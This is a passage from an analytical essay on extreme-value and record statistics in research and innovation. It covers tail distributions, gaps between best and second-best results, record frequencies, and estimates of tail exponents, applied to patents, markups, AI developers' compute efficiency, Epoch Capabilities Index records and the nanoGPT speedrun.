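F̄(M_N) × e(M_N), or about e(M_N)/N.

Under the exponential tail in the example, the gain per draw is 0.001 after a thousand draws and 0.000001 after a million. If each draw is an experiment that costs $1,000, raising the best result by one unit costs about $1 million after a thousand draws and $1 billion after a million. The next improvement has an expected size of 1 in both cases. The gain per draw falls by a factor of a thousand only because improvements become a thousand times rarer.

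Under the normal distribution, the gain per draw falls by a factor of about 1,400, again almost entirely because successes become rarer. Under the Pareto, it falls by a factor of only 32, from 0.032 to 0.001, because each success is larger, which partly offsets the drop in frequency.

The approximation needs some care with heavy tails. The true average gain after a thousand Pareto draws is 0.028, close to the 0.032 above. But putting the average best of a thousand such draws, 56.1, into e(M_N)/N gives 0.056, twice the true figure. This overstates the gain because it multiplies the average size of the next improvement by its average chance, even though a lucky run of draws makes the next improvement larger but less likely.

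### When new attempts build on the current best

The expected percentage size of improvements stays constant with a Pareto tail, but this does not produce steady growth by itself. *Innovation as a search process*, a lecture note on Kortum's model, points out that with a fixed number of researchers, the frequency of improvements falls towards zero because researchers "keep searching through the same old distribution" after the best technique has improved. The note's alternative is to let the lowest possible draw rise in proportion to the current best. If the lowest possible draw is always half the current best and α = 2, every draw has a one-in-four chance of setting a record, however advanced the technology is.

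The same change has a stronger effect for the other tails. Suppose each attempt modifies the best existing method and multiplies its performance by a random factor whose distribution never changes. The expected percentage improvement is then constant, even if the factors are normal, because each attempt starts from the current best. The conclusions for each tail shape apply when researchers keep drawing performance from one fixed distribution. New AI training methods often build on the best existing one, so the distribution of the factors may matter more for them, along with whether it gets worse as the easy changes run out.

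## Calculating the gap between the best and second-best result

When a laboratory finds the best training method so far and keeps it secret, its rivals must use the best method they found themselves. In the example of the thousand teams, the best change had a multiplier of 3 and the second-best had 2.5, so a rival with the second-best change needs 20% more computing power to match the leader. The lead measures this advantage between laboratories that drew from the same distribution. It affects how much a discovery is worth to its owner, and therefore how much anyone will spend looking for one.

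The lead is M_N − S_N, where M_N is the best of N draws and S_N is the second-best. Given S_N, the best draw is a random draw from the part of the distribution above S_N, so the expected lead is the average of the mean excess e(S_N). As N grows, the expected lead shrinks if the mean excess falls at higher levels and grows if it rises.

### Exponential tails and Rényi's representation

Suppose N components start running at the same moment, and each has an exponential lifetime with rate θ. The first failure comes after 1/(Nθ) on average. Components with exponential lifetimes don't age, so the remaining lifetimes of the other N − 1 are still exponential with rate θ, and the next failure takes another 1/((N − 1)θ) on average. This continues until one component is left, which lasts a further 1/θ on average. The longest lifetime is the best draw, so the gap between the best and second-best draws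 is the time the last component runs alone. This gap has an exponential distribution with mean 1/θ for any N ≥ 2.

This is a special case of a result that carries the name of the mathematician Alfréd Rényi. As Viharos, in *Generalized Rényi statistics*, sets it out, the k-th smallest of N exponential draws is

Y₁/N + Y₂/(N − 1) + … + Y_k/(N − k + 1),

where the Ys are independent exponential variables with mean 1/θ. Adding all N terms gives an expected best draw of (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)/θ, which is close to (ln N + 0.58)/θ. Extra draws raise the best by adding more small gaps lower down, and the average gap at the top stays the same.

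The second-best draw leads the third by 1/(2θ) on average, and the third leads the fourth by 1/(3θ). A leader therefore tends to be twice as far ahead of the runner-up as the runner-up is ahead of third place, even when everyone is equally good at research. The lead is below 69% of its average half the time and more than three times its average 5% of the time, so one observed lead is weak evidence about θ.

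### Pareto tails

The logarithm of a Pareto draw has an exponential tail with rate α. The gap between the logarithms of the best and second-best draws is then exponential with mean 1/α, which means that

Pr(M_N/S_N > r) = r^(−α) for r ≥ 1.

When draws are Pareto with exponent α, the ratio of best to second-best is also Pareto with exponent α, for every N of at least 2. The ratio of a new record to the old best has the same distribution, so with α = 2 the median lead is again 41%, and a quarter of leaders are more than twice as good as the runner-up.

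The average ratio is likewise α/(α − 1) when α is above 1. Because the gaps in Rényi's representation are independent, the ratio does not depend on the level of S_N, so the expected best is α/(α − 1) times the expected second-best. Subtracting one from the other gives

E[M_N − S_N] = E[M_N]/α.

The absolute gap between the best and second-best draws grows like N^(1/α), as the best draw does. With α = 2 and a minimum draw of 1, the gap averages 28 after a thousand draws and 886 after a million.

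One check on these figures works for any tail. The N-th draw has a 1/N chance of being the best so far, and if it is, it raises the best result by the lead. The expected lead is therefore N times the expected gain from the N-th draw. Under the Pareto distribution above, the thousandth draw adds about 0.028 to the best result on average, which again gives an expected lead of about 28.

### Normal and lognormal tails

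For a normal distribution, the mean excess is nearly the same at the second-best draw as at the best. The expected lead is therefore close to the expected next improvement, about σ/√(2 ln N). With σ = 1, this formula gives 0.33 for N = 100 and 0.19 for N = 1,000,000, slightly below the true averages of 0.36 and 0.20. Increasing the number of draws by a factor of 10,000 reduces the lead by a little less than half.

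The table compares four tails, using the same parameters as the earlier tables. The last column is the expected lead divided by the expected best draw. Each cell gives the value at 100 draws, then at 1,000,000.

| Distribution | Expected lead | Lead as a share of the best draw |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.36 → 0.20 | 14% → 4% |
| Exponential | 1 → 1 | 19% → 7% |
| Lognormal | 4.6 → 26 | 34% → 20% |
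| Pareto, α = 2 | 8.9 → 886 | 50% → 50% |

Nagaraja, Bharath and Zhang (2014), in *Spacings around an order statistic*, show that Rényi's pattern holds approximately for every distribution in the Gumbel class once N is large. After rescaling, the top gap is exponential and the next is half as large on average. For Pareto-like tails, the raw gaps are neither exponential nor independent of each other. Someone who saw the top few results from many separate searches could therefore tell a Pareto tail from a normal one. Telling a normal tail from a lognormal one this way is much harder, because they differ in how the average top gap changes with N.

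### Laboratories that make many draws

A laboratory usually makes many draws, so it may own the second-best result as well as the best. Its lead over its rivals is then larger than the gap between the top two draws. Suppose a laboratory makes a share p of a large number of exponential draws. It holds the best one with probability p, and when it does, its expected lead over the best draw from any other laboratory is

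(1 + p/2 + p²/3 + …)/θ = −ln(1 − p)/(pθ).

Each term is one of Rényi's gaps multiplied by the chance that the leading laboratory also made every other draw above that gap. The expected lead is 1.39/θ for two equal laboratories and 1.05/θ for ten. A laboratory that makes 90% of the draws leads by 2.56/θ on average when it has the best result. These figures stay the same if every laboratory doubles its researchers, but if only the largest one does, its expected lead grows, even under an exponential tail. Under a Pareto tail, the same formula gives the expected lead in logarithms, with α in place of θ.

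### Prices and markups

Economists care about the lead because it limits the price a firm can charge, as in Kortum's model. A firm whose technique is 20% more productive than the next best can charge up to 20% above its own cost. If the distribution of productivity has a Pareto tail, the distribution of this markup stays the same however much research has been done.

Jones points out that thin tails make such markups vanish. With an exponential tail, the lead stays at 1/θ while the best draw grows, so the lead shrinks as a percentage of the best draw. In his recipe model, going from 20 ingredients to 40 reduces it from about 7% to about 3.5%. Firms would then earn less from each innovation and do less research, so growth would slow. Jones verifies that steady growth is still possible if researchers are allocated optimally, so the problem is firms' incentives. He treats this as a reason to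 look for another theory of markups, though it could also be evidence against thin tails.

*The Impact of Competition on Prices with Numerous Firms* (Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues, 2016) works out how markups change with the number of firms. In the simplest version of the model, each firm's product has a random quality, and a consumer buys the one with the highest quality minus price. The best firm wins by charging M_N − S_N above cost, where N is now the number of firms. In the main model, firms set prices before they know how much a consumer will like each product. With many firms, the markup is then proportional to the expected lead, because a firm's price matters most when its product is the consumer's favourite.

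With normally distributed tastes, the markup in a market with 1,000 firms is 47% of the markup with ten firms, and with a million firms it is 32%. In the standard Cournot model, where markups are inversely proportional to the number of firms, the markup with a million firms would be only a hundred-thousandth of the markup with ten. Under lognormal and Pareto tails, more competitors raise the markup. When there are many firms, a 1% increase in their number changes the markup by about 1/α percent for Pareto tails and by about zero percent for the whole Gumbel class, which includes both the normal, where the markup slowly falls towards zero, and the lognormal, where it rises without limit.

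Gabaix and colleagues find that an exponential tail keeps markups constant, while Jones finds that it makes them vanish. The results are consistent because the units differ. Consumers in the first model compare quality and price in money, so the markup depends on the difference between the best and second-best results. Firms in Jones's discussion differ in productivity, so the markup depends on their ratio.

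Gabaix and colleagues cite mutual funds as a real example of high markups in crowded markets, with markups above 1% of assets in most categories, even those with hundreds of funds. This is evidence against the Cournot prediction, but it doesn't identify the tail, since a normal distribution would also leave markups high. Markups could also be high because investors find funds hard to compare.

### Efficiency differences between AI developers

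Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimate that some AI developers use training compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. This ratio mostly measures dispersion among developers rather than the size of the leader's lead.

The data cover 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They exclude reasoning models, which spend extra compute while answering, because nobody has published how much extra compute they use. Each model has a training compute figure and a score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. A regression predicts the log-odds of the score from the logarithm of compute, adjusting for three release periods and for the developer. Ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, so a developer has an efficiency multiplier of 10 if its models' log-odds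 are 0.79 higher than their compute and release period would predict.

The 61-fold figure compares the most efficient developers with a group of small developers outside the ten main ones. The regression coefficients imply multipliers of about 61.6 for Nvidia, 60.7 for Microsoft, 23 for the Chinese company 01-AI and 2.3 for DeepSeek, the lowest of the ten. Nvidia is 27 times as efficient as DeepSeek but only 1.5% more efficient than Microsoft. The standard errors of the top two coefficients are more than ten times the difference between them, so the two developers are effectively tied.

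If efficiency multipliers were Pareto draws, adding more developers would also widen the spread between best and worst, but it would not, on average, put the leader any further ahead of the runner-up. With N developers, the logarithm of the ratio between best and worst would average (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1))/α, which rises with N. The logarithm of the ratio between best and second-best would average 1/α for any N.

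A developer's multiplier is also an average over its models, while the lead concerns only the best draw. If all developers drew independently from the same distribution, their averages would converge as they released more models. Lasting differences suggest that they draw from different distributions, or that each keeps reusing its own past discoveries. Within a single developer, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency are 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Some of that spread probably arises because models specialised for other tasks can look inefficient on MMLU-Pro.

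Mertens and colleagues may overstate some of the advantages because they calculate compute from a model's own size and training data. This leaves out the compute used for any larger "teacher" model that helped train it. They list teacher models as a possible source of a developer's advantage. A company that trains a large model and then uses it to teach a small one would look more efficient than it is.

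The ranking of developers changes for larger models. In a separate regression on the 61 models from the main developers with above-median compute, xAI comes first, about 1.7 times as efficient as OpenAI. The standard errors are again larger than the difference, and the compute figures for large proprietary models are estimates by outsiders.

For the most capable models, efficiency differences between developers seem to matter much less than budgets. The log-odds of the score rose by 2.5 from Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, to GPT-4.5, the best in the last. Training compute grew almost 5,000-fold between the two models, which alone accounts for a rise of 2.9. Shared technical progress accounts for another 0.7 and the difference between the two developers for 0.3, but GPT-4.5's low efficiency by OpenAI's own standards offsets much of this. A laboratory with the second-best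 method could therefore build the best model if it had enough extra compute.

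## Counting how often records occur

The tail of the distribution affects the size of the next improvement, but not the chance that a given draw is an improvement. Suppose researchers make n independent draws from one continuous distribution, so that ties don't happen. The best draw is equally likely to be in any of the n positions, so the chance that the nth draw is the best so far, and therefore a record, is 1/n.

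Adding up these chances gives the expected number of records in N draws:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N ≈ ln N + 0.577.

The first draw always counts as a record. The expected number of records is 5.2 for 100 draws, 7.5 for 1,000 and 14.4 for a million. A company that tests a thousand changes one at a time and always keeps the best so far will therefore adopt seven or eight of them on average, whatever the tail of the distribution. Glick writes in *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards* that most people, including mathematicians, guess a much higher number. He applies the result to timber testing. A laboratory can find the weakest of 1,000 beams by breaking only seven or eight on average, because it can stop loading each beam once that beam survives the load that broke the weakest one so far.

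The expected number of records in N draws equals the expected best of N exponential draws with mean 1, because each record under that distribution raises the best by 1 on average.

Krug shows in *Records in a changing world* that whether one draw sets a record is independent of whether a later one does. The order of the first 50 draws, for example, doesn't affect whether the 51st beats them all. Because of this independence, the number of records is approximately Poisson when N is large. For 1,000 draws the standard deviation is 2.4, so anywhere from three to twelve records would be unremarkable.

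Glick checked the formula against 65 years of monthly rainfall in Vancouver. He counted record highs and record lows for each calendar month, then read every series backwards and counted again. The 48 counts averaged 4.77 records, and the formula gives 4.76. The close match is partly luck, because the counts reuse the same 12 series and the forward highs alone averaged 4.17.

Record counts can also show that draws do not come from one fixed distribution. Fewer than 5% of random sequences of 100 draws contain ten or more records, so a sequence with many more than that probably has a trend.

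### Waiting for the next record

After N draws, the next n contain no record if the best of all N + n is among the first N. The chance of that is

N/(N + n).

The median wait is therefore about N further draws, and one wait in ten is longer than 9N. If a thousand teams each try one change a month for a year, there is an even chance that one of them will beat the best result so far from any team within the next year, and a 10% chance that this will take more than nine years. If the number of teams doubled after the first year, the median wait would be six months.

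The average wait is infinite. It equals the sum of the chances of still waiting after 0, 1, 2, … further draws, which is

1 + N/(N + 1) + N/(N + 2) + …,

and this sum grows without limit. The result looks odd next to a median of N, but it comes from not knowing how lucky the current best was. If researchers knew that one draw in 20,000 would beat it, they would wait 20,000 draws on average. Without that knowledge, they have to allow for the possibility that the current best is a one-in-a-billion result, and such possibilities become rare too slowly to keep the average finite. Looking back is easier. Krug points out that if a record occurred at draw 1,000, the one before it came at about draw 500 on average.

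Records from a fixed distribution become further apart. Glick reports that the median wait between the second and third records is 4 draws, and the medians for the next six waits are 10, 26, 69, 183, 490 and 1,316. Each is about 2.7 times the previous one, and the ratio approaches e. If a field has a constant number of researchers who all draw from the same distribution, each record should therefore typically last nearly three times as long as the one before.

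### When the number of draws grows each year

Most research fields grow, and a larger number of draws each year can offset the lengthening waits. M. C. Yang worked out by how much in 1975, in a model that Krug reviews. Let D_n be the number of draws made in year n. The best draw to date is equally likely to be any of those made so far, so the chance that year n produced it is

P_n = D_n/(D_1 + D_2 + … + D_n).

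If the number of draws grows by a factor a each year, this chance tends to 1 − 1/a. Growth of 4% a year gives a 3.8% chance of a new record each year, and annual doubling gives 50%. Slower kinds of growth cannot keep the chance constant. If D_n grows like n^k, then P_n is about (k + 1)/n. A field that adds the same number of researchers every year (k = 1) has a 4% chance of a record in its fiftieth year and a 2% chance in its hundredth.

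Yang's formula counts a year once, however many times the record changes during it. When results arrive one after another, a single year can produce several records. If the cumulative number of draws rises from T to aT during the year, the expected number of successive records is

1/(T + 1) + 1/(T + 2) + … + 1/(aT) ≈ ln a.

| Growth in draws per year | Chance of at least one record in a year | Expected number of successive records in a year |
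|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3.8% | 0.04 |
| Twofold | 50% | 0.69 |
| Tenfold | 90% | 2.3 |
| Thousandfold | 99.9% | 6.9 |

The two measures are nearly equal for slow growth but very different for fast growth. The last column also shows that more frequent records require much faster growth. Going from 2.3 records a year to 6.9 requires thousandfold annual growth instead of tenfold.

Human lifespans fit Yang's model fairly well. Medford and Vaupel (2019), in *Human lifespan records are not remarkable but their durations are*, studied 1,943 people who died between 1899 and 2014 at a verified age of 110 or more. Their number grew by nearly 7% a year, which implies a long-run chance of about 6% a year of a new record. The model predicts about 8 records, and there were 10, counting the first death in the data. The basic formula, which doesn't use a growth rate, gives almost the same prediction, since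 ln 1,943 + 0.577 is 8.1.

The predicted average wait of 15.8 years is four or five years longer than the observed one. Medford and Vaupel attribute the difference to falling death rates among the very old, which would mean the distribution itself improved. But the standard deviation of the predicted number of records is 2.4, so chance could easily explain the difference too.

### Olympic records and improving populations

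Yang developed his model to explain Olympic records, but it predicted too few of them. He estimated that the population supplying the athletes grew by a factor of about 1.08 from one Games to the next. That implies a 7.4% chance of a new record at each Games, or one about every 54 years. Olympic records fall much more often than that, so he concluded that population growth was not enough to explain them.

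Glick describes a similar comparison from the 1950s, in which the statisticians Foster and Stuart found records far more often in British athletics championships than in annual rainfall at Oxford. He observes that recruitment and training had intensified over the previous century, while people had done little to change the weather.

Ballerini and Resnick therefore let the athletes improve. In their 1985 model, which Krug also reviews, the result in period n is a random draw plus a steady gain, c × n. The chance of a record then settles at a constant above zero even if the number of competitors never changes. If each period's result has a Gumbel distribution with scale b, which measures its spread, the constant is

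1 − e^(−c/b).

The chance of a record depends on the gain per period relative to the spread, b. A gain of one tenth of b gives a 9.5% chance, and a gain equal to b gives 63%.

This is Yang's formula with a = e^(c/b). For exponential-type tails, raising every draw by c has the same effect on the best result as making e^(c/b) times as many draws. We therefore cannot determine from a count of records whether a field has more researchers or better starting points. To separate the two, we need an independent estimate of how fast the number of draws grew, as Yang had for the athletes.

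Steady improvement changes how often records occur but need not change the margin by which each record beats the last. If the distribution has an exponential tail, the average margin stays the same after the whole distribution moves up, provided the current best is still in the tail.

Distributions can also widen, as when the International Rice Research Institute collected more varieties for breeders to cross. Krug calculates the number of records when the spread grows like a power of n, and in this case the number depends on the tail. With a Pareto tail, it still grows like ln n, though faster than for a fixed distribution. With exponential and normal tails, it grows like (ln n)². With draws spread evenly up to a rising limit, it grows like √n. Widening adds the most records when the tail is thinnest, because many earlier results are then close to the record, so a small increase in spread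 gives many new draws a chance to beat it.

### Testing growth models with patents

Jones uses the frequency of records to choose between his growth model and Kortum's. In both models, a patent is a record, so the number of patents per year should be about ln a, where a is the annual growth factor of cumulative draws. In Kortum's model, draws grow at a steady percentage rate, so the flow of patents is constant. In Jones's combinatorial model, one more ingredient doubles the number of recipes, which adds ln 2, or about 0.69, expected records. A growing research workforce adds more ingredients each year than the year before, so the flow of patents should rise exponentially.

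The surge in patents to US inventors since 1985 is only part of the rise. In 2019 the US Patent Office granted 390,000 patents, just over half of them to foreign inventors. Jones considers this total the relevant number, because a country benefits from the ideas it uses, wherever they come from. He calculates that under Kortum's model the rise would have increased the rate of economic growth eightfold, which did not happen. Patenting also rose across most fields. Between 1950 and 1990, before most of the surge that accompanied legal reforms, patents declined in only 8 of 129 technology classes, mainly ones like leather and railways whose industries were shrinking or moving abroad.

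Legal reforms should matter less for the most important patents. Kelly and colleagues, whose data Jones uses, searched the text of patents for "breakthroughs", meaning patents that differ from earlier ones and resemble later ones. The annual number rose about fourfold between 1900 and 1980 and roughly eightfold between 1980 and 2002. It rose steadily until the late 1930s, collapsed during the Second World War, and changed little from 1950 to 1980. Computing and electronics account for much of the later rise. From 1950 to 2002, breakthroughs grew by 3.9% a year overall but by 2.0% a year outside that field. Academic publications have grown similarly, by 3.3% to 4.4% a year since 1970, depending on the database.

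None of these series counts records as the model defines them. Most academic papers do not report a result as better than all earlier ones, and a patented invention has to be new but need not be better than the best existing technique. Jones acknowledges that the measures are imperfect. He also notes that long, variable lags must separate breakthroughs from their economic effects, since US income per person grew steadily through the century while the number of breakthroughs did not.

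Even a perfect count of records would not identify the tail, because the probability of a record is the same for every tail. A rising flow of records shows only that cumulative draws grew faster than a steady percentage rate, or that the distribution improved, as it did for athletes. Jones's conclusion that steps are small depends on the separate fact that economic growth did not speed up. The patent series are decent evidence against Kortum's constant flow but much weaker evidence for thin tails.

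### Records on the Epoch Capabilities Index

AI models have set a series of records whose dates and sizes are known. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a comparison of how long each model had held the top score. In the table behind that comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4 held the record from March 2023, and 22 later models each set a new one, the last of them GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, which works out to about seven records a year.

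At least five of the 22 beat a model released the same day, as GPT-5.2 Pro did with GPT-5.2. This probably explains why The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts only 17 changes at the top since February 2024. It reports a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

A fixed distribution with a constant number of draws cannot produce this pattern, because each record would typically last nearly three times as long as the one before. GPT-4 stayed at the top for about a year, and Epoch AI reports that no later model has stayed there even a third as long.

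If the distribution stays fixed, an expected 22 records in three years requires the cumulative number of draws to grow by a factor of e^22, or about 3.6 billion, which is more than a thousandfold each year. If laboratories had made a thousand draws by the time of GPT-4, they would have needed over three trillion by the time of GPT-5.5 Pro. Luck doesn't help much, because even if the expected number was only 14, which gives about a 3% chance of 22 or more records, the number of draws would still have had to grow about 90-fold a year.

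In Jones's recipes, ten new techniques allow 1,024 times as many combinations, so adding about ten a year would be enough if researchers could always pick out the best combination. But laboratories could test only a tiny share of the combinations, and knowing in advance which ones are promising improves the distribution they draw from.

It is much more likely that the distribution has been moving up, as it did for athletes. Laboratories train each generation of models with more computing power and start from the best methods they know. In the earlier comparison of Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5, extra training compute alone accounted for more than the whole rise in the benchmark score. The record rate is therefore weak evidence of how many researchers or experiments the laboratories had.

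The sizes of the steps are more informative. The 22 steps average 1.6 points on the index, with a standard deviation also close to 1.6. An exponential distribution has a standard deviation equal to its mean, so the steps look like those from an exponential tail that keeps moving up. This test is weak because the ratio of standard deviation to mean often differs from 1 by about 0.2 with 22 exponential steps, and because steps far out in a normal tail are also nearly exponential.

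Recent steps have been smaller. The Epoch AI table contains ten new records from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro, with an average step of 1.1 points, compared with about 2.0 for the twelve before them. Two groups of steps from the same exponential distribution would differ by this much about one time in five. Much of the difference also comes from companies releasing more than one model on the same day. Counting same-day releases as one reduces the ten records to six and raises the average step to 1.9. Overall progress did not slow. The top score rose at about 16 points a year over those months, close to the 15 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the period after April 2024 and about twice the earlier rate.

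The number of records depends only on which model scores higher, so rescaling the index would not change it. Conclusions about step size do depend on the scale, which is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and designs the index so that ten points should be equally impressive at any level. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of task, measured in human working time, that models could complete in tests by the evaluator METR. On that conversion, the average record lengthens the tasks by about 25%. Equal steps on the index would then keep getting larger in hours.

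The companies also choose which draws to make public. A laboratory whose new model falls just short of a rival's can keep training until the model sets a record. Another can release three small upgrades instead of one large one. Both practices add records that a random sequence of draws would not contain, and the second also makes the steps between records smaller. Some developers may optimise for particular benchmarks, which would raise their models' scores without making the models more capable in general.

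Some of the 22 may not be real records. The uncertainty interval runs from 147.3 to 156.3 for GPT-5's score and from 158.4 to 170.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro's, so both intervals are several times wider than the average step. The step from Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-5.2 was only 0.3 points. Epoch AI also recalculates all the scores together as new results arrive, which can change the order of two models this close even if neither has been tested again.

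## Estimating the tail from observed improvements

Comparing the average step on the Epoch Capabilities Index with the standard deviation was only a rough test of the tail. Hydrologists and insurers use a longer procedure. They choose a unit, list every result above a threshold, plot the mean excess, fit a standard distribution to the excesses, estimate α, and check whether a lognormal would fit just as well. Every step depends on the largest results, and research produces few of them.

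### Choosing the unit and listing the results

The unit comes first because the exponent depends on it. Squaring a quantity with a Pareto tail, for example, halves α.

The list should contain every improvement above the threshold, including those that nobody adopted. Missing improvements don't bias the estimate if they are all below the threshold. But if larger improvements above the threshold are more likely to be reported, the tail will seem heavier than it is. For example, if the chance of reporting an improvement is proportional to its size, a true α of 3 will look like 2.

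### Fitting the generalised Pareto distribution

The mean-excess plot shows, for each threshold u, the average amount by which the listed results above u exceed it. The line tends to rise for a heavy tail and fall for a thin one. Its right-hand end is unreliable because each point there averages only a few results, and the line falls to zero at the largest result even when the tail is heavy.

The next step is to fit the generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses. Under this distribution, the chance that a result above the threshold exceeds it by more than t is

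(1 + ξt/β)^(−1/ξ),

where β sets the scale and ξ, the shape parameter, sets the tail. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−t/β), an exponential tail. When ξ is positive, the tail is Pareto-like with α = 1/ξ, so the mean is infinite if ξ is 1 or more. When ξ is negative, there is a ceiling at β/|ξ| above the threshold. For ξ below 1, the mean excess at a height v above the threshold is

(β + ξv)/(1 − ξ),

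which is a straight line. The expected next improvement therefore grows, stays level or shrinks according to whether ξ is positive, zero or negative.

The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem justifies using the generalised Pareto distribution for many kinds of data. If the best of N draws has one of the three limit laws, the excesses over a threshold approach a generalised Pareto distribution as the threshold rises towards the top of the range. The fit is exact for Pareto draws: a draw above u exceeds u + t with probability (1 + t/u)^(−α), which is the formula above with ξ = 1/α and β = u/α. It is also exact for draws spread evenly below a ceiling, with ξ = −1.

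The theorem does not specify how high the threshold must be. It also does not separate the normal from the lognormal, since both approach ξ = 0, even though the next improvement shrinks under the normal and grows under the lognormal. Their ξ values differ only at finite thresholds. At the threshold that one draw in a thousand exceeds, the slope of the mean excess corresponds to a ξ of about −0.07 for a normal distribution and 0.2 for a lognormal with σ = 1.

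The standard error of the estimated ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of results above the threshold. Distinguishing a ξ of −0.07 from zero by two standard errors takes about 700 such results, or 700,000 draws at this threshold. With 20 results, the standard error is about 0.2, which is too large to distinguish even the lognormal from an exponential.

### The Hill estimate and the lognormal check

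If the tail looks heavy, the Hill estimate gives α directly. For the k results X₁ to X_k above u,

α ≈ k / (ln(X₁/u) + … + ln(X_k/u)).

This works because the logarithm of a Pareto draw has an exponential tail with rate α, so its average excess is 1/α. The standard error is about α/√k.

The formula gives a positive α for any data, even data without a Pareto tail. Above the one-in-a-thousand level, for example, it gives about 12 for normal draws and 8 for exponential ones. Analysts therefore calculate α at many thresholds and look for a range where it stays constant. If they choose the threshold after seeing the results, they can often find one that gives the conclusion they want.

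A lognormal with a large spread can pass for a power law over a wide range. Its elasticity, the local equivalent of α, rises by about 2.3/σ² each time x grows tenfold. With σ = 1 the bend is obvious, but with σ = 3 the elasticity rises by only about 0.26. The usual check is to fit both distributions to the same results and compare their likelihoods, meaning how probable each makes the observed values. With few large results, the likelihoods are usually too close to show which distribution fits better.

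### Exponents for films, drugs and patents

In *Economic returns of research*, Sornette and Zajdenweber used film revenues to estimate the distribution of returns to research, because they could not find good data on research itself. They argued that films and research both depend on talent, investment and luck. They estimated an exponent of 1.3 for the 100 highest-earning films of 1993 and about 1.5 for the top films of each year from 1977 to 1994. Both estimates imply a finite mean and an infinite variance. In 1993, *Jurassic Park* earned 2.5 times as much as the runner-up. With an exponent of 1.5, a lead at least that large would occur in about a quarter of years. They fitted the film data carefully, but they had no evidence that research has the same exponent.

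The drug industry is closer to the subject. The economists Grabowski and Vernon estimated the present value of new drugs' lifetime sales and grouped the drugs into tenths. In *Economy of Scales in R&D with Block-busters*, Sornette reports an exponent of about 2/3 from his own unpublished fit to those groups. He also cites a 1965 study by F. M. Scherer with an exponent below 0.5 for sales per drug. Both estimates imply an infinite mean.

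Real drug sales cannot exceed what the world spends on health, so their mean is not literally infinite. But Sornette calculates that, with an exponent of 2/3, the best seller accounts for about a third of a company's total sales however many drugs (N) it has, and that typical sales per drug grow like √N.

Scherer's 1998 study subtracted production and marketing costs from sales and found a thinner tail. Sornette replies that subtracting a fixed cost bends the plot even if sales follow an exact power law. But his formula produces the bend only where profits are small compared with the cost, so it cannot explain a thinner tail among the largest profits. In *Nurturing Breakthroughs* (2007), Sornette later describes Scherer's tails for drug profits, university patent royalties and the stock-market returns of start-ups as compatible with an exponent below 1, with the curvature at small returns.

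Harhoff and Scherer studied the value of about 800 high-value patents. According to Sornette, they found that a lognormal, which has a finite mean, fit the values most closely, and they strongly rejected a power law for the whole sample. But their test doesn't rule out a Pareto tail, since a distribution can be lognormal for most patents and Pareto for the top few percent.

Silverberg and Verspagen (2007) argue for this mixed picture in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*. They applied the Hill estimator to patent citations and some financial returns, and a related method to values that patent holders had reported in bands. The exponents were around 3 to 5 for citations but 0.6 to 1 for financial returns.

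| Measure | Estimated tail | Is the mean finite? |
|---|---|---|
| Film revenue | Pareto, α ≈ 1.5 | Yes |
| Discounted sales per drug | Pareto, α ≈ 2/3 | No |
| Value of about 800 patents | Lognormal | Yes |
| Patent citations | Pareto, α ≈ 3 to 5 | Yes |
| Financial returns on patents | Pareto, α ≈ 0.6 to 1 | No |

Value may rise faster than citations do, which would explain the gap between the exponents for citations and money. If value were proportional to the fifth power of citations, for example, a citation exponent of 4 would imply a value exponent of 0.8. Sales can also have a much heavier tail than quality, because a slightly better drug may take most of the market. Therefore, none of these exponents can be used as a substitute for the exponent of AI efficiency multipliers.

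### The nanoGPT speedrun

A public competition has produced data closer to efficiency multipliers. In the modded-nanoGPT speedrun, people try to train a language model with 124 million parameters as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next word. Karpathy's version took 45 minutes in May 2024. Wang (2026) reported a time of 77.34 seconds in June 2026.

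The list of records in GitHub's *Modded-NanoGPT* runs to record 41, which took 2.345 minutes in October 2025. The log speed-up of each record is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the old time to the new one. Record 12 cut the time from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes, a log speed-up of 0.36, while record 41's log speed-up was 0.006. The organisers changed the timing rules and software after record 21, which raised record 21's time from 2.933 to 3.014 minutes. Record 22 has to be compared with the later figure, or it would look slower than record 21.

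This gives 40 steps. The table shows the results of the procedure at five thresholds. The last column gives the Hill estimate for the ratio of old time to new, calculated as the reciprocal of the mean log excess.

| Threshold (log speed-up) | Steps above it | Mean excess | Hill α, log speed-ups | Hill α, ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 24 | 0.099 | 0.72 | 10.1 |
| 0.04 | 18 | 0.108 | 0.96 | 9.2 |
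| 0.06 | 14 | 0.116 | 1.15 | 8.6 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 0.132 | 1.41 | 7.6 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 0.122 | 2.18 | 8.2 |

The Hill estimate for log speed-ups does not settle as the threshold changes. It implies an infinite mean at a threshold of 0.04 but a finite one at 0.06. The mean excess is much steadier, and its changes are within the sampling error. Taken at face value, the log speed-ups look exponential, so the ratios look Pareto with an α of about 9.

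Fitting the generalised Pareto distribution to the 18 steps above 0.04 gives ξ = 0.16, with a standard error of 0.27, so its sign is unknown. Fitting it to all 40 steps gives ξ = 0.57, a clearly heavy tail. A lognormal has about three times the likelihood on the same 40 steps, which is weak evidence in its favour.

These fits differ greatly on the chance that a record is a large step, such as a tenfold speed-up, the size of multiplier that Amodei says companies find every once in a while. When fitted to all 40 steps, the generalised Pareto puts that chance at about 1 in 500 and the lognormal at about 1 in 800. When fitted only to the 18 steps above 0.04, the generalised Pareto gives about 1 in 40,000 and the exponential gives 1 in 2.6 billion. The data barely favour one of these last two fits over the other.

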